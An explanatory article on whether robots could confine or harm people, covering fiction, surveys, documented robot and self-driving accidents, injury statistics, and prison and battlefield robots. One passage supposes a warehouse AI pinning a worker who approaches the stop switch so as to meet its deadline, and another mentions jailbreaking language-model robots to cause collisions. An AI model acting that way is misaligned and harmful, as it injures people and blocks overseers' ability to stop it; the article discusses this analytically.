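# Could robots be used to confine or harm people? Speculative scenarios and documented risks

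## What do people fear from robots, and which different dangers does the fear combine?

People who say they fear robots may have different dangers in mind. One person may worry about being knocked down by a delivery robot, another about a government sending armed drones into their street, and a third about an artificial intelligence (AI) some day taking over millions of machines and turning them on everybody. Accidents already happen, and records allow a partial count of them, but the case for expecting mass control or killing by robots rests on argument and forecast. Because people describe all these fears in the same words, they can easily mistake evidence about one danger for evidence about another.

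### Robots, autonomy and embodied AI

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and physically acts on them, controlled by a program. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because it detects a table leg and steers around it. Drones and self-driving cars also qualify. A chatbot does not, because it cannot physically act on its surroundings. Many people nonetheless consider chatbots robots. *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026), a survey release from the measurement-technology company Hexagon, reports that 56% of British adults and 76% of Chinese adults counted AI chatbots as robots.

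Robots vary in how much they do without a person. In remote operation, a person steers the machine from a distance and makes the important decisions, as a wedding photographer does with a camera drone. In autonomous operation, the machine's own program determines what it does next, though the degree of autonomy varies. A robot lawnmower picks its path and returns to its charger unaided, but its decisions are limited to mowing the lawn. A narrow autonomous system performs one bounded task, such as driving a taxi or patrolling, without moment-to-moment human control. A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different physical tasks, and most current attempts are humanoids. The household version would load the dishwasher, fold the laundry and take out the rubbish.

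The newest of these terms is embodied AI, an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical body. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as the overlap of two older categories. Classical robots, such as factory arms, have bodies but little ability to reason, while "agentic" AI, software that carries out tasks on its own initiative, mostly has no body. Their everyday examples are robots that deliver packages, guard public spaces or look after people in homes for the elderly. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to distinguish recent products from ordinary robots. The term still marks a real difference for safety. A typical factory arm repeats movements that engineers specified in advance, whereas a robot run by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into motion can do things that nobody specified.

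### Three stories that shaped the fear

The word "robot" entered English through a story about robots exterminating humanity. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, took it from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their masters. In the play, an island factory assembles robots from organic matter and sells them cheaply all over the world as workers. Helena, who campaigns for the robots' rights, persuades a company scientist, Dr Gall, to secretly alter their character. Ten years into the new robot economy, the robots revolt, storm the factory and kill everyone in it except Alquist, the head of construction. They spare him because he works with his hands, as they do. They later search the world for other survivors and find none.

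While the managers wait for the attack, they argue about its cause. Gall thinks his changes made the robots aware of their strength and taught them to hate. According to Popular Science's 2014 essay *Robots Are Evil*, Busman, the commercial director, blames the disaster on how many robots the company sold. The managers also wonder whether they should have built separate robots for each nation, unable to understand one another, so that no revolt could spread.

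The essay objects to treating any of this as prophecy. It argues that Čapek's robots stand for the working class, and that constant talk of fictional killer machines makes it harder to think clearly about real ones that might kill. The objection is fair about the play, since an allegory about labour isn't evidence about machines. The essay's technical reassurance is less convincing now. It quotes the roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson, who called a walking, talking AI "very fanciful", but eleven years later Perlo and colleagues were describing robots that act on instructions in ordinary language.

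Isaac Asimov called stories about hostile machines "the Frankenstein complex", and he wrote a different kind. In "Runaround" (1942) he set out three laws built into every robot. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. In principle, the laws prevent robots from rebelling and also stop a wicked owner from using one to hurt someone, because the robot must refuse the order. But the words "through inaction" require the robot to prevent harm, and the laws do not specify how far it may go to do so.

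Jack Williamson built the story "With Folded Hands" on that duty. Astounding Science Fiction (1947) printed it in July 1947 under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" Underhill, who sells clumsy household machines in a small town, finds that a rival has opened a showroom run by its own products, small black "humanoids" that tell him they "require no human service". Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They work for nothing, replace police officers and bank tellers, ruin Underhill's business, and forbid one activity after another because somebody might get hurt. They perform brain surgery on anyone who resists, which leaves the person content.

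Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. He designed them after a war that his own earlier discovery had caused, and he made sure that no one could misuse them as weapons. He and Underhill try to stop them with a beam aimed at Wing IV, the planet they spread from, but fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who wakes without his memories and says he is happy. At the end of the story, Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

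In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Stoddard reads the story as a reply to Asimov rather than a return to the monster tale. The plot supports this reading, since no humanoid malfunctions or hates anyone, and each does what its motto requires. People had mostly feared that robots would slaughter them, and the story added the fear that robots would imprison them for their own good.

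### What surveys measure

Polls suggest that unease is common, although few ask about robots hurting people. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens from an opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 3.8 points. When asked how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", 18% said they were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, and 38% not very or not at all concerned. The rest were unsure.

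That 45% doesn't measure how many Americans fear robots, because the question names no mechanism. Someone who pictures an engineered disease gives the same answer as someone who pictures marching machines. Americans also seldom think of robots first when they hear the term "AI". In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey from February of that year, 8% of US adults named robots or science fiction as the first technology they associate with AI, compared with 29% who named chatbots.

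Another YouGov question asked whom people trust more to make decisions about the use of deadly force. Of those asked, 53% chose the leaders of the US military, 3% chose AI systems used by the military, 16% trusted both equally and 28% were not sure. The question did not measure how much people trust either one, and respondents who distrust both could not say so.

Hexagon's survey about robots covered 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. When adults said what worried them most about the growing use of robots at work, 51% cited hacking or misuse, 41% physical malfunction or harm, and 41% the loss of jobs. The hacking answer referred to "data and systems", so it does not show that half of adults fear someone will take control of a robot and injure them with it. The company adds that machines "going rogue" are not the public's top concern, but its release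 gives no figure for that worry.

The same release argues that anxiety falls as people see more robots. The British results fit this claim. Only 30% of British adults had seen or used a robot in real life, the lowest share among the nine countries, and 52% worried that "something might go wrong", the highest. But in China, where 75% had seen or used one, the highest share, 44% were worried, about the same as the 45% in the United States. South Korea had the least worry, at 29%. Nine national averages cannot establish that exposure reduces fear, and the company that issued the release has an interest in that conclusion because it supplies makers of autonomous systems.

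People's comfort with robots seems to depend a good deal on the setting. In the Hexagon data, 63% of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, and 46% with robots in the home. Semafor reported a similar pattern in a US survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and YouGov, in which most people accepted robots in a shop's stock room but only 39% accepted them at the self-checkout. Steve Weber, a Breakwater partner, said robotics still feels "a little bit distant" and that the anxiety centres on jobs.

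A poll's wording can also create the fear it reports. An older survey of 2,000 British adults for the IT company SQS first reminded people of films in which intelligent robots malfunction and kill, then asked how far away that technology was. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator* turned the replies into a headline that 62% believe killer robots will become reality. Even a well-worded poll records only how people feel about whatever the question brings to mind. Other kinds of evidence are needed to establish how often robots injure people and whether a machine could hold someone captive.

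### One injury, three possible causes

Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot, strong enough to carry a loaded shelf, pins a worker against a rack. Security camera footage might look the same in each of the following cases.

In the first case, a faulty scanner fails to detect a person in the robot's path, so the robot keeps driving. This is accidental harm, meaning an injury that no one intended and that the robot was not programmed to cause.

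A person might also use the robot to hurt the worker deliberately. A colleague with a grudge could drive it into the worker, or an outsider could do so after hijacking it (taking control of a robot that belongs to someone else). The outsider may not need to break into anything. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robots run by language models can be "jailbroken", meaning that a user's wording gets the model to ignore its safety rules, and that an attacker could use this to cause deliberate collisions. All of these are human-directed harm because a person chose the injury, even if the robot did much of the steering itself.

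The remaining possibility is that an AI system chose to pin the worker. Such a system might run the whole warehouse with the goal of meeting a shipping deadline. If the worker walked towards the switch that stops the line, the system could calculate that pinning him with a robot would keep the line moving, and send one. In this case every sensor works, nobody gave the order, and the company would have forbidden it. This is machine-initiated harm, which an AI system chooses as a means to its own goal against the wishes of those responsible for it. A system with goals that its developers and users did not intend is called misaligned, and whether one would act this way is much disputed.

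Perlo and colleagues divide harm into purposeful and accidental, and list misaligned behaviour among the causes of accidents. That is defensible, since the developers intended no injury, but it hides a practical difference. A better scanner would prevent the sensor accident, but it would only give a misaligned system more exact information about where the worker stands.

Some cases are borderline. A manager who switches off a safety scanner to speed up work takes a risk, perhaps a criminal one, but does not intend to injure anyone, so the harm is still accidental. A commander who releases an armed drone has chosen to have someone killed, so the harm is human-directed even if the drone selects the target.

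The same causes can take away a person's freedom without injury. The pinned worker was restrained, meaning that direct physical contact or a device on the body stopped him from moving. If the robot had instead blocked the only exit from an aisle, it could have confined him without touching him. Confinement means keeping someone in a place against their will, whether by a barrier, a threat or a physical hold. A jammed brake, a supervisor or an AI system could cause the robot to block the exit.

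### Three questions to ask of any scenario

The fear of robots combines harm that nobody chooses, harm that a person chooses and harm that an AI system chooses. Evidence about the first comes from accident records, about the second from the conduct of armies, police forces and criminals, and about the third from research on how AI systems behave.

The scenarios also differ in what kind of robots they need, and how many. Pinning one worker takes one heavy machine for a few seconds. Holding a town would take many machines that can climb stairs, open doors, and restrain people who struggle. They would have to keep this up for weeks, with something to recharge and repair them. Williamson saw this difficulty. The ordinary machines in his story cannot even recharge their own batteries, so he had to invent humanoids that need no human help.

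The last question is whether one cause can affect many robots at once. If a thousand robots have the same weak sensor and it wears out on different days, they have a thousand separate accidents. If they all receive the same faulty update overnight, they may all fail the next morning, which is a linked failure. A hijacker who gets into the server that commands a fleet could similarly control many robots at once.

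| Scenario | Who chooses the harm? | What bodies and numbers? | One cause through many machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and a robot pins a worker | Nobody | One heavy machine, for seconds | Only if a shared fault strikes at the same time |
| A hijacker turns a warehouse fleet on the staff | A person | Dozens of machines already in the building | Yes, through the system that commands them |
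| The revolt in *R.U.R.* | The robots | Workers in every country, able to fight | Yes, because robots everywhere can join the revolt |
| The captivity in "With Folded Hands" | The humanoids, against their inventor's wishes | Enough to staff whole planets, with no human upkeep | Yes, through the directive they all follow |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Robots could cause harm on a large scale without having any desires. Perlo and colleagues imagine a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a physical jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. An AI system could also choose to hurt someone but control only one slow cart.

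## How do robots and self-driving machines injure people by accident?

In the three cases that follow, which courts and investigators reconstructed in detail, the machine mostly did what its program told it to do. The accidents happened because the program had incorrect information about where a person was, or none at all. Some other robot accidents start with a mechanical or electrical failure.

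### A robot that senses parts but not people

Factories traditionally keep industrial robots inside cages because a large arm that cannot detect people will swing just as hard when somebody is in the way. The cage gives much less protection to technicians, who have to go inside when something jams, than to people outside it.

Wanda Holbrook was such a technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan plant that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. The assembly line where she died on 7 July 2015 had six enclosed zones, and the walls between them dropped partway so that robots could pass parts across. A worker who needed to enter a zone had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it. The worker then fixed a tagged lock to the open door to keep it from closing, because the robots would not restart while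 it was open.

In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out the sequence of events that both sides considered most likely. A robot in zone 150 had reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to fetch a welded hitch, failed to pull it free, and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook, who was already in zone 150, had to stand in zone 140 to guide the arm by hand with a wired control panel. She stepped over the wall instead of walking round to the other door, and nobody knows why. Because she had not pressed the button at that door, the robots in zone 140 still had power, and the wall between zones 140 and 130 stayed down.

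A robot in zone 130 brought a new hitch whenever sensors in zone 140 registered an empty holder. The sensors detected hitches, not people, and could register a holder as empty if its hitch shifted by four millimetres. This seems to have happened after Holbrook moved the stuck arm. The robot reached in with a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already in place. The welding robots then started work.

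Her husband sued Prodomax, the company that had built the line. Prodomax argued that she had misused the equipment, and he did not dispute that. But under Michigan law, a manufacturer can still be liable for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. The judge ruled that Prodomax had foreseen this misuse, since its engineering manager said the walls were there to stop people from crossing. In zone 150, the lowered wall stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a raised platform. Within hours of the death, the line was reprogrammed to shut down every zone when anyone opened a single door. The husband argued that Prodomax should have programmed it that way from the start. Bloomberg Law reported that the two sides reached a confidential settlement midway through the trial, so there was no verdict on that question.

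### A car that kept changing its mind about what it saw

A machine built to detect people can still misidentify them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The car carried radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and none of them reported a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave her.

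| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
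| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to each type of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally be expected to keep moving along that lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. If the new label was "other", the object had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. As Herzberg crossed the road, the software kept relabelling her and restarting its prediction. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

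When the software finally placed her in the car's path, Uber's design held back the brakes for one second while the system checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. If that would not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

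At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 miles an hour (19.3 metres per second) and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from Herzberg. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d, which here is about 8.4 m/s². That is more than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but less than the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. This rough calculation ignores the time that brakes take to build up force, so it doesn't prove that the car could have stopped, but hard braking would still have reduced the speed of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

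After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and braked as hard as its limit allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's systems available again. None of these changes required new technology, which suggests that Uber could have made the car much safer before it went on the road.

### The person who was supposed to be watching

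Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. It required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene when the car failed to respond. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her final long glance began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

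The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and they named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also held Uber responsible for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator's longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing happened. People can learn from experiences like that to think looking away is safe. Other contributing factors the investigators listed included Herzberg's crossing at that spot while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of tests.

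The operator failed to do her one job, but the car's design was also at fault. The car did not alert her when it began to hold back the brakes. It alerted her a second later, with 0.2 seconds left, when even someone watching the road could have done very little. A human supervisor is an effective safeguard only if the design gives that person enough time to react and some reason to stay alert.

### A recovery manoeuvre with someone under the car

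On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the event as a side-impact collision and started to pull over. The taxi dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) while she was pinned underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

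A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet because its software misjudged the collision and started a routine meant to make the situation safer, pulling over. That routine makes sense after an ordinary side collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but not when a person is under the car. *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, from Fox Business, summarises the findings of the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Without those errors, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

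Cruise paid for this investigation, hiring Exponent for the technical analysis and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the crash from the published findings, which included only a redacted version of the technical part. These are good reasons for caution about who knew what inside the companies, but weaker reasons to doubt the physical sequence of the crash, because a firm that wanted to flatter Cruise is unlikely to have invented such a damaging account.

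Cruise's early accounts to some regulators left out the dragging, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed and Fortune described. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that the department did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Such omissions also matter for robot injury statistics, which often rely on companies' reports about their own machines.

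### How many workers robots have killed or injured

The best count of deaths comes from the United States. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and read the descriptions to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. That is fewer than two a year in a workforce of well over 100 million, although most of those people never go near a robot. Layne's data don't include the hours people spend working on or beside robots, which we would need to work out the danger for someone like Holbrook.

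Layne found that stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths. In 32 cases, the robot made direct contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, and where the task was recorded, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Holbrook was doing this kind of work. Layne also describes similar cases from earlier investigations, including a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. In the first known US case, in 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a man at a car plant and kept working. His colleagues found him 30 minutes later.

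Layne thinks he probably missed some deaths, because a keyword search finds only those whose descriptions contain the right words. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency where he works, had earlier identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That is about 50% more than Layne found, over a slightly shorter period, which supports his view. The gap may also come from different definitions of "robot", since Layne found no agreed one, but both counts put the total in the dozens.

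Layne's figures show no sign of a surge in deaths. He counted 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. If American factories followed the world trend even loosely, deaths per robot fell. NIOSH predicted in 2017 that deaths would increase as robots became more common, but Layne's data end too early to test that.

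Injuries are far more common than deaths, and most are minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims involving a robot, about 54 a year, in an insurance system that covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work, and the most frequent diagnoses were open wounds and bruises. Six people became permanently unable to work, and one claim was for death benefits.

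Many of these accidents did not involve a moving robot. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and another tenth came from falls, slips and trips. In 19% of claims, the robot had no power. A count of "robot-related injuries" therefore includes people who strained their backs while working beside a robot, and treating it as a count of people hit by robots would overestimate the danger.

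Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better technology may explain the decline, but they had no count of robots or exposed workers, so they could not calculate a rate or rule out other causes. The data also exclude some employers that insure themselves. Perlo and colleagues, by contrast, cite several reports of industrial injuries increasing after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Both findings can be true, since Suresh and colleagues mention international research in which injury rates rose during the first years after factories in developing countries adopted robots, then fell as safety rules caught up.

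The best nationwide source on serious injuries is the set of reports that US employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) after an amputation or a hospital admission. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues identified 77 robot accidents in those reports between 2015 and 2022. Finger amputations account for much of the recorded harm, and they want designers to concentrate on preventing these once contact has occurred. They also recommend collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or arm.

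### Whether driverless cars injure fewer people than drivers do

Cars allow a better comparison than factory robots because injuries per mile are easy to calculate. The most detailed figures come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In a 2025 paper in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, Waymo's own researchers compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries.

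The company's role is a reason for caution but not dismissal, since crash reports are largely public and outsiders can check much of the work. Counting human drivers' crashes is the harder problem. Drivers leave many minor crashes unreported to the police, while operators of driverless cars must report theirs to the federal government, so the researchers have to estimate how many human crashes are missing. If they estimate too many, Waymo looks safer than it is. This matters less for serious injuries, which seldom go unrecorded.

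Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, worked out the arithmetic in 2016, when American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were equally dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e<sup>−rn</sup>, where r is the death rate per mile. That chance falls below 5% only after about 275 million miles, and the 2025 study covered roughly a fifth of that distance. Its results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same roads, but they cannot establish how the death rates compare. They also apply only to Waymo's system, and are not evidence about the other companies' cars involved in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes.

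### Humanoids without a fence

Humanoid robots have no record of this kind, and the evidence about them so far consists of single incidents and one lawsuit. They also lack the cages that have kept factory deaths low, because their makers want them to work in kitchens, shops and hospital corridors. Developers train much of the robots' software in simulation, and Perlo and colleagues note that models trained this way often fail to act as intended in the real world, a problem roboticists call the "reality gap". They also give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen next.

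In February 2026, news reports described a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, striking a man as the robot got up from the ground. A fallen robot has to swing and push with its limbs to stand, and a bystander who leans in to help is within their reach. As with Cruise's pullover, the robot will make the same movement whether or not anyone is there if its software does not check for people first. Press reports cannot establish whether that was the fault in this case, but an investigation with access to the robot's data could.

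Another humanoid kicked a child at a show in June 2026. A person was reportedly operating it remotely. If so, the kick is poor evidence about what autonomous robots do. The important questions are what the operator could see and why a child was standing within reach of the robot's legs. The kick would still count as accidental harm unless the operator meant to hit the child.

A former safety engineer at Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it dismissed him after he warned managers that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure disputed his account and said it dismissed him for poor performance. The claim about skulls is his allegation, not a court's finding, and it concerns what the robots could do, not an injury that anyone suffered. To judge whether he is right, outsiders would need the force measurements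 and details of how the company took them.

### What happens when a humanoid falls over

A humanoid robot on two legs has to keep balancing, and when it fails, it can fall on whoever or whatever is beside it. Its weight and height are enough to estimate this danger. The fall releases energy E = mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is the height through which its centre of mass drops.

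If a small humanoid robot weighing 32 kg, a little less than a G1, falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 190 joules (32 × 9.81 × 0.6). This is about the same energy as a 19 kg weight dropped from one metre, which would hurt an adult badly if it landed on the head and could do worse to a toddler.

Larger robots are dangerous out of proportion to their height, because the energy of a fall grows with the fourth power of height if a robot's proportions and materials stay the same. Doubling every dimension makes the robot eight times as heavy and gives its centre of mass twice as far to fall, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. At double the size, the 32 kg robot would weigh 256 kg and release about 3,000 joules when it fell.

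An increase in height from 1.3 metres to 1.75 metres, the height of an adult, is more realistic than a household robot of 256 kg. By the same rule, the mass would rise to about 78 kg and the energy to about 620 joules, more than three times that of the small machine. Makers can keep the mass below this with lighter frames and smaller batteries, but a 60 kg robot of that height would still release about 470 joules.

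These figures are upper limits on the energy the person underneath absorbs. The floor and the robot's joints absorb some of it, and a robot can reduce the blow by bending its knees or putting out an arm as it falls. Injury also depends on how abruptly the body stops the robot. If a person absorbs 190 joules over 10 centimetres, the average force is 1,900 newtons. If a hard edge hits bone and stops within 2 centimetres, the average force is 9,500 newtons. Designers can therefore do a lot to reduce injury with padding and rounded surfaces, even without making the robot lighter.

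Cutting the power stops a bolted-down factory arm, but it may make a standing humanoid robot fall on the person it was about to hit. A wet floor or an empty battery would also be enough to make the robot fall, even if it perceives its surroundings correctly. The simplest protection is to keep a distance, which for a 1.75-metre robot means nearly two metres. That is hard to do in a kitchen while the robot loads the dishwasher.

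## Have robots been used to guard, capture or hold people?

Confining someone usually takes longer than injuring them, and it involves several different jobs. For example, a shop guard who detains a thief first has to notice the theft. He then keeps the thief in the back office until the police arrive, standing in front of the door and warning him not to run. If the thief runs anyway, the guard may grab his arm. If the police take hours, somebody has to bring the thief water, and call a doctor if he collapses.

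During the evening, the guard performs the five tasks of confinement: detecting a person, blocking their way, threatening force, gripping their body, and sustaining them with food and medical care. A captor can often skip some of these, since a locked door or a pointed gun may be enough. Holding someone for more than a few days requires the last task, because people die without water.

A headline about a robot that guards or captures people could refer to any of these tasks. In all but a few of the cases described here, robots mostly watched and threatened people, while humans and buildings did the confining.

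### Robots in prisons

Prison services have experimented with robots for more than a decade. South Korea planned a trial in Pohang for 2012, with wheeled robots that would patrol the corridors, look for signs of violence or self-harm, and let staff talk to prisoners from a distance. In 2025, Israel introduced a robot at Ela Prison that travels along a rail, so it cannot follow a prisoner who walks away from the rail. Russia's Samara region had a pilot in 2026.

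Singapore has published more detail about its own machine, PROTECT (Prisons RObot To Eradicate Conflicts and Threats). The Singapore Prison Service (2026) developed it with HTX, the government's science and technology agency for public safety, and presented it on 3 September 2026. It is 157 cm tall and weighs 510 kg, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*.

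PROTECT patrols set routes by itself and steers around obstacles. It sends live video and sound to a control centre, where officers can take over the steering. If a fight breaks out, an officer sends the robot there, views the scene through its cameras and gives orders through its speaker. If the inmates don't obey, the officer can remotely set off a very loud acoustic device, a light meant to distract them, or an irritant spray. The spray reaches five metres and lasts about 20 seconds, which gives other officers time to arrive. At a demonstration in Changi Prison Complex, two officers pretended to fight, and the robot, under remote control, drove straight through a plastic chair, stopped and sprayed them with water.

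Descriptions of the robot disagree about whether it can recognise a fight. The Straits Times first reports that it will "patrol and detect" such situations, but later cites the Prison Service as saying that for now it cannot detect them and act on its own. Lianhe Zaobao's *三台监狱巡逻监管机器人下月起试用* quotes an HTX engineer as saying that the onboard AI model only recognises humans. By that description, the robot would identify two men fighting or playing basketball only as two humans, and an officer watching the video would have to tell the difference. The prisons also have a separate system of fixed cameras with software that looks for unusual behaviour.

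PROTECT therefore helps with detection, and it can carry out a threat only when an officer triggers it. None of the tools the Prison Service lists can grip anyone. Officers still have to seize people who are fighting, and staff feed the inmates and treat their injuries. The walls already block the way out effectively, and Singapore Prison Service's *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025* records no escapes from custody that year, before the robot trial. At 510 kg, the machine could obstruct a corridor, or crush somebody against a wall if an operator made a mistake, but the service does not present blocking as one of its uses.

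The service wants help controlling violence in its prisons. The assault rate rose 41%, from 54.4 per 10,000 inmates in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025. The service attributes this partly to more young offenders and more prisoners on remand. A robot that arrives first could spare officers from walking into a fight without knowing who has a weapon. But an officer in a control room may be quicker to use the spray than one who would have to stand in it, and the spray can reach nearby inmates who aren't fighting. The service says officers must follow rules of engagement and remain responsible for every decision.

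The trial was due to start in October 2026, so it has no results yet. It will use one robot in each of three institutions, which the service has not named. The Straits Times reports that the trial will last three months, while Lianhe Zaobao reports four. Berita Harian's *Robot Penjara Mula Beronda Oktober Ini* (2026) reports that it will run until January 2027, which could fit either length. The robots will work only during yard time, when inmates are outside their cells.

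Even a successful trial is unlikely to show whether the robot reduces violence. If each of the three institutions holds 1,000 inmates, their inmates would commit about 23 assaults a year at the 2025 rate, or about six in three months, including those away from the yard. A drop from six to three could easily be due to chance. The trial could still show how often officers used the spray, how long they took to reach the scene, and whether the robot got in their way.

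Before PROTECT, the prison service's tactical unit was testing another machine that could send back video, spray irritants and emit a distracting light, according to an article carried by the security trade fair Milipol Asia-Pacific. The next step may be humanoid robots with hands. Singapore aims to introduce humanoids in its public safety services by 2028, and CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* (2026) lists searching cells among their planned uses. They are still in training and do not patrol the streets autonomously for now, according to Correio do Estado's *Policiais robôs já são realidade em Singapura*, although its headline says robot police officers are already a reality. In prisons, they are learning to find contraband in cells and belongings, which takes dexterity but doesn't involve holding a person who might resist.

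### The first surrender to a ground robot

In Ukraine, military robots have helped to capture armed people, whereas prison robots work among people who are already locked up. The robots used in these captures are uncrewed ground vehicles with wheels or tracks, usually accompanied by aerial drones.

O'Grady and Korolchuk (2025) reconstructed the first such capture for the Washington Post in *Ukraine's Land Drone Use Doubles As Russian Troops Fear Of Them Grows*, using interviews with commanders of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade and footage the brigade supplied. The capture took place in the Kharkiv region in June 2025, after Russian soldiers had held a dugout there for about two weeks against repeated attacks. The Ukrainians drove a small robot carrying three anti-tank mines into the dugout, where it exploded. They then sent a second robot with 138 pounds (63 kg) of explosives, and it stopped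 a few feet from the entrance.

A Russian soldier then put his head out with a piece of cardboard that read "WE WANT TO SURRENDER". An aerial drone flew lower to show that its crew had understood and tilted to signal which way to walk. Two unarmed men followed it down a lane to waiting Ukrainian troops, who ordered them to the ground and took them into custody. The crew later drove the robot into an empty field and blew it up.

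The robot's only contribution to the capture was the threat of an explosion, which was very credible because another robot had just exploded in the same place. It had no camera, so it could not detect the surrender. Its operator steered it using video from the aerial drone. If nobody had been watching that video, the two men's sign would have gone unseen.

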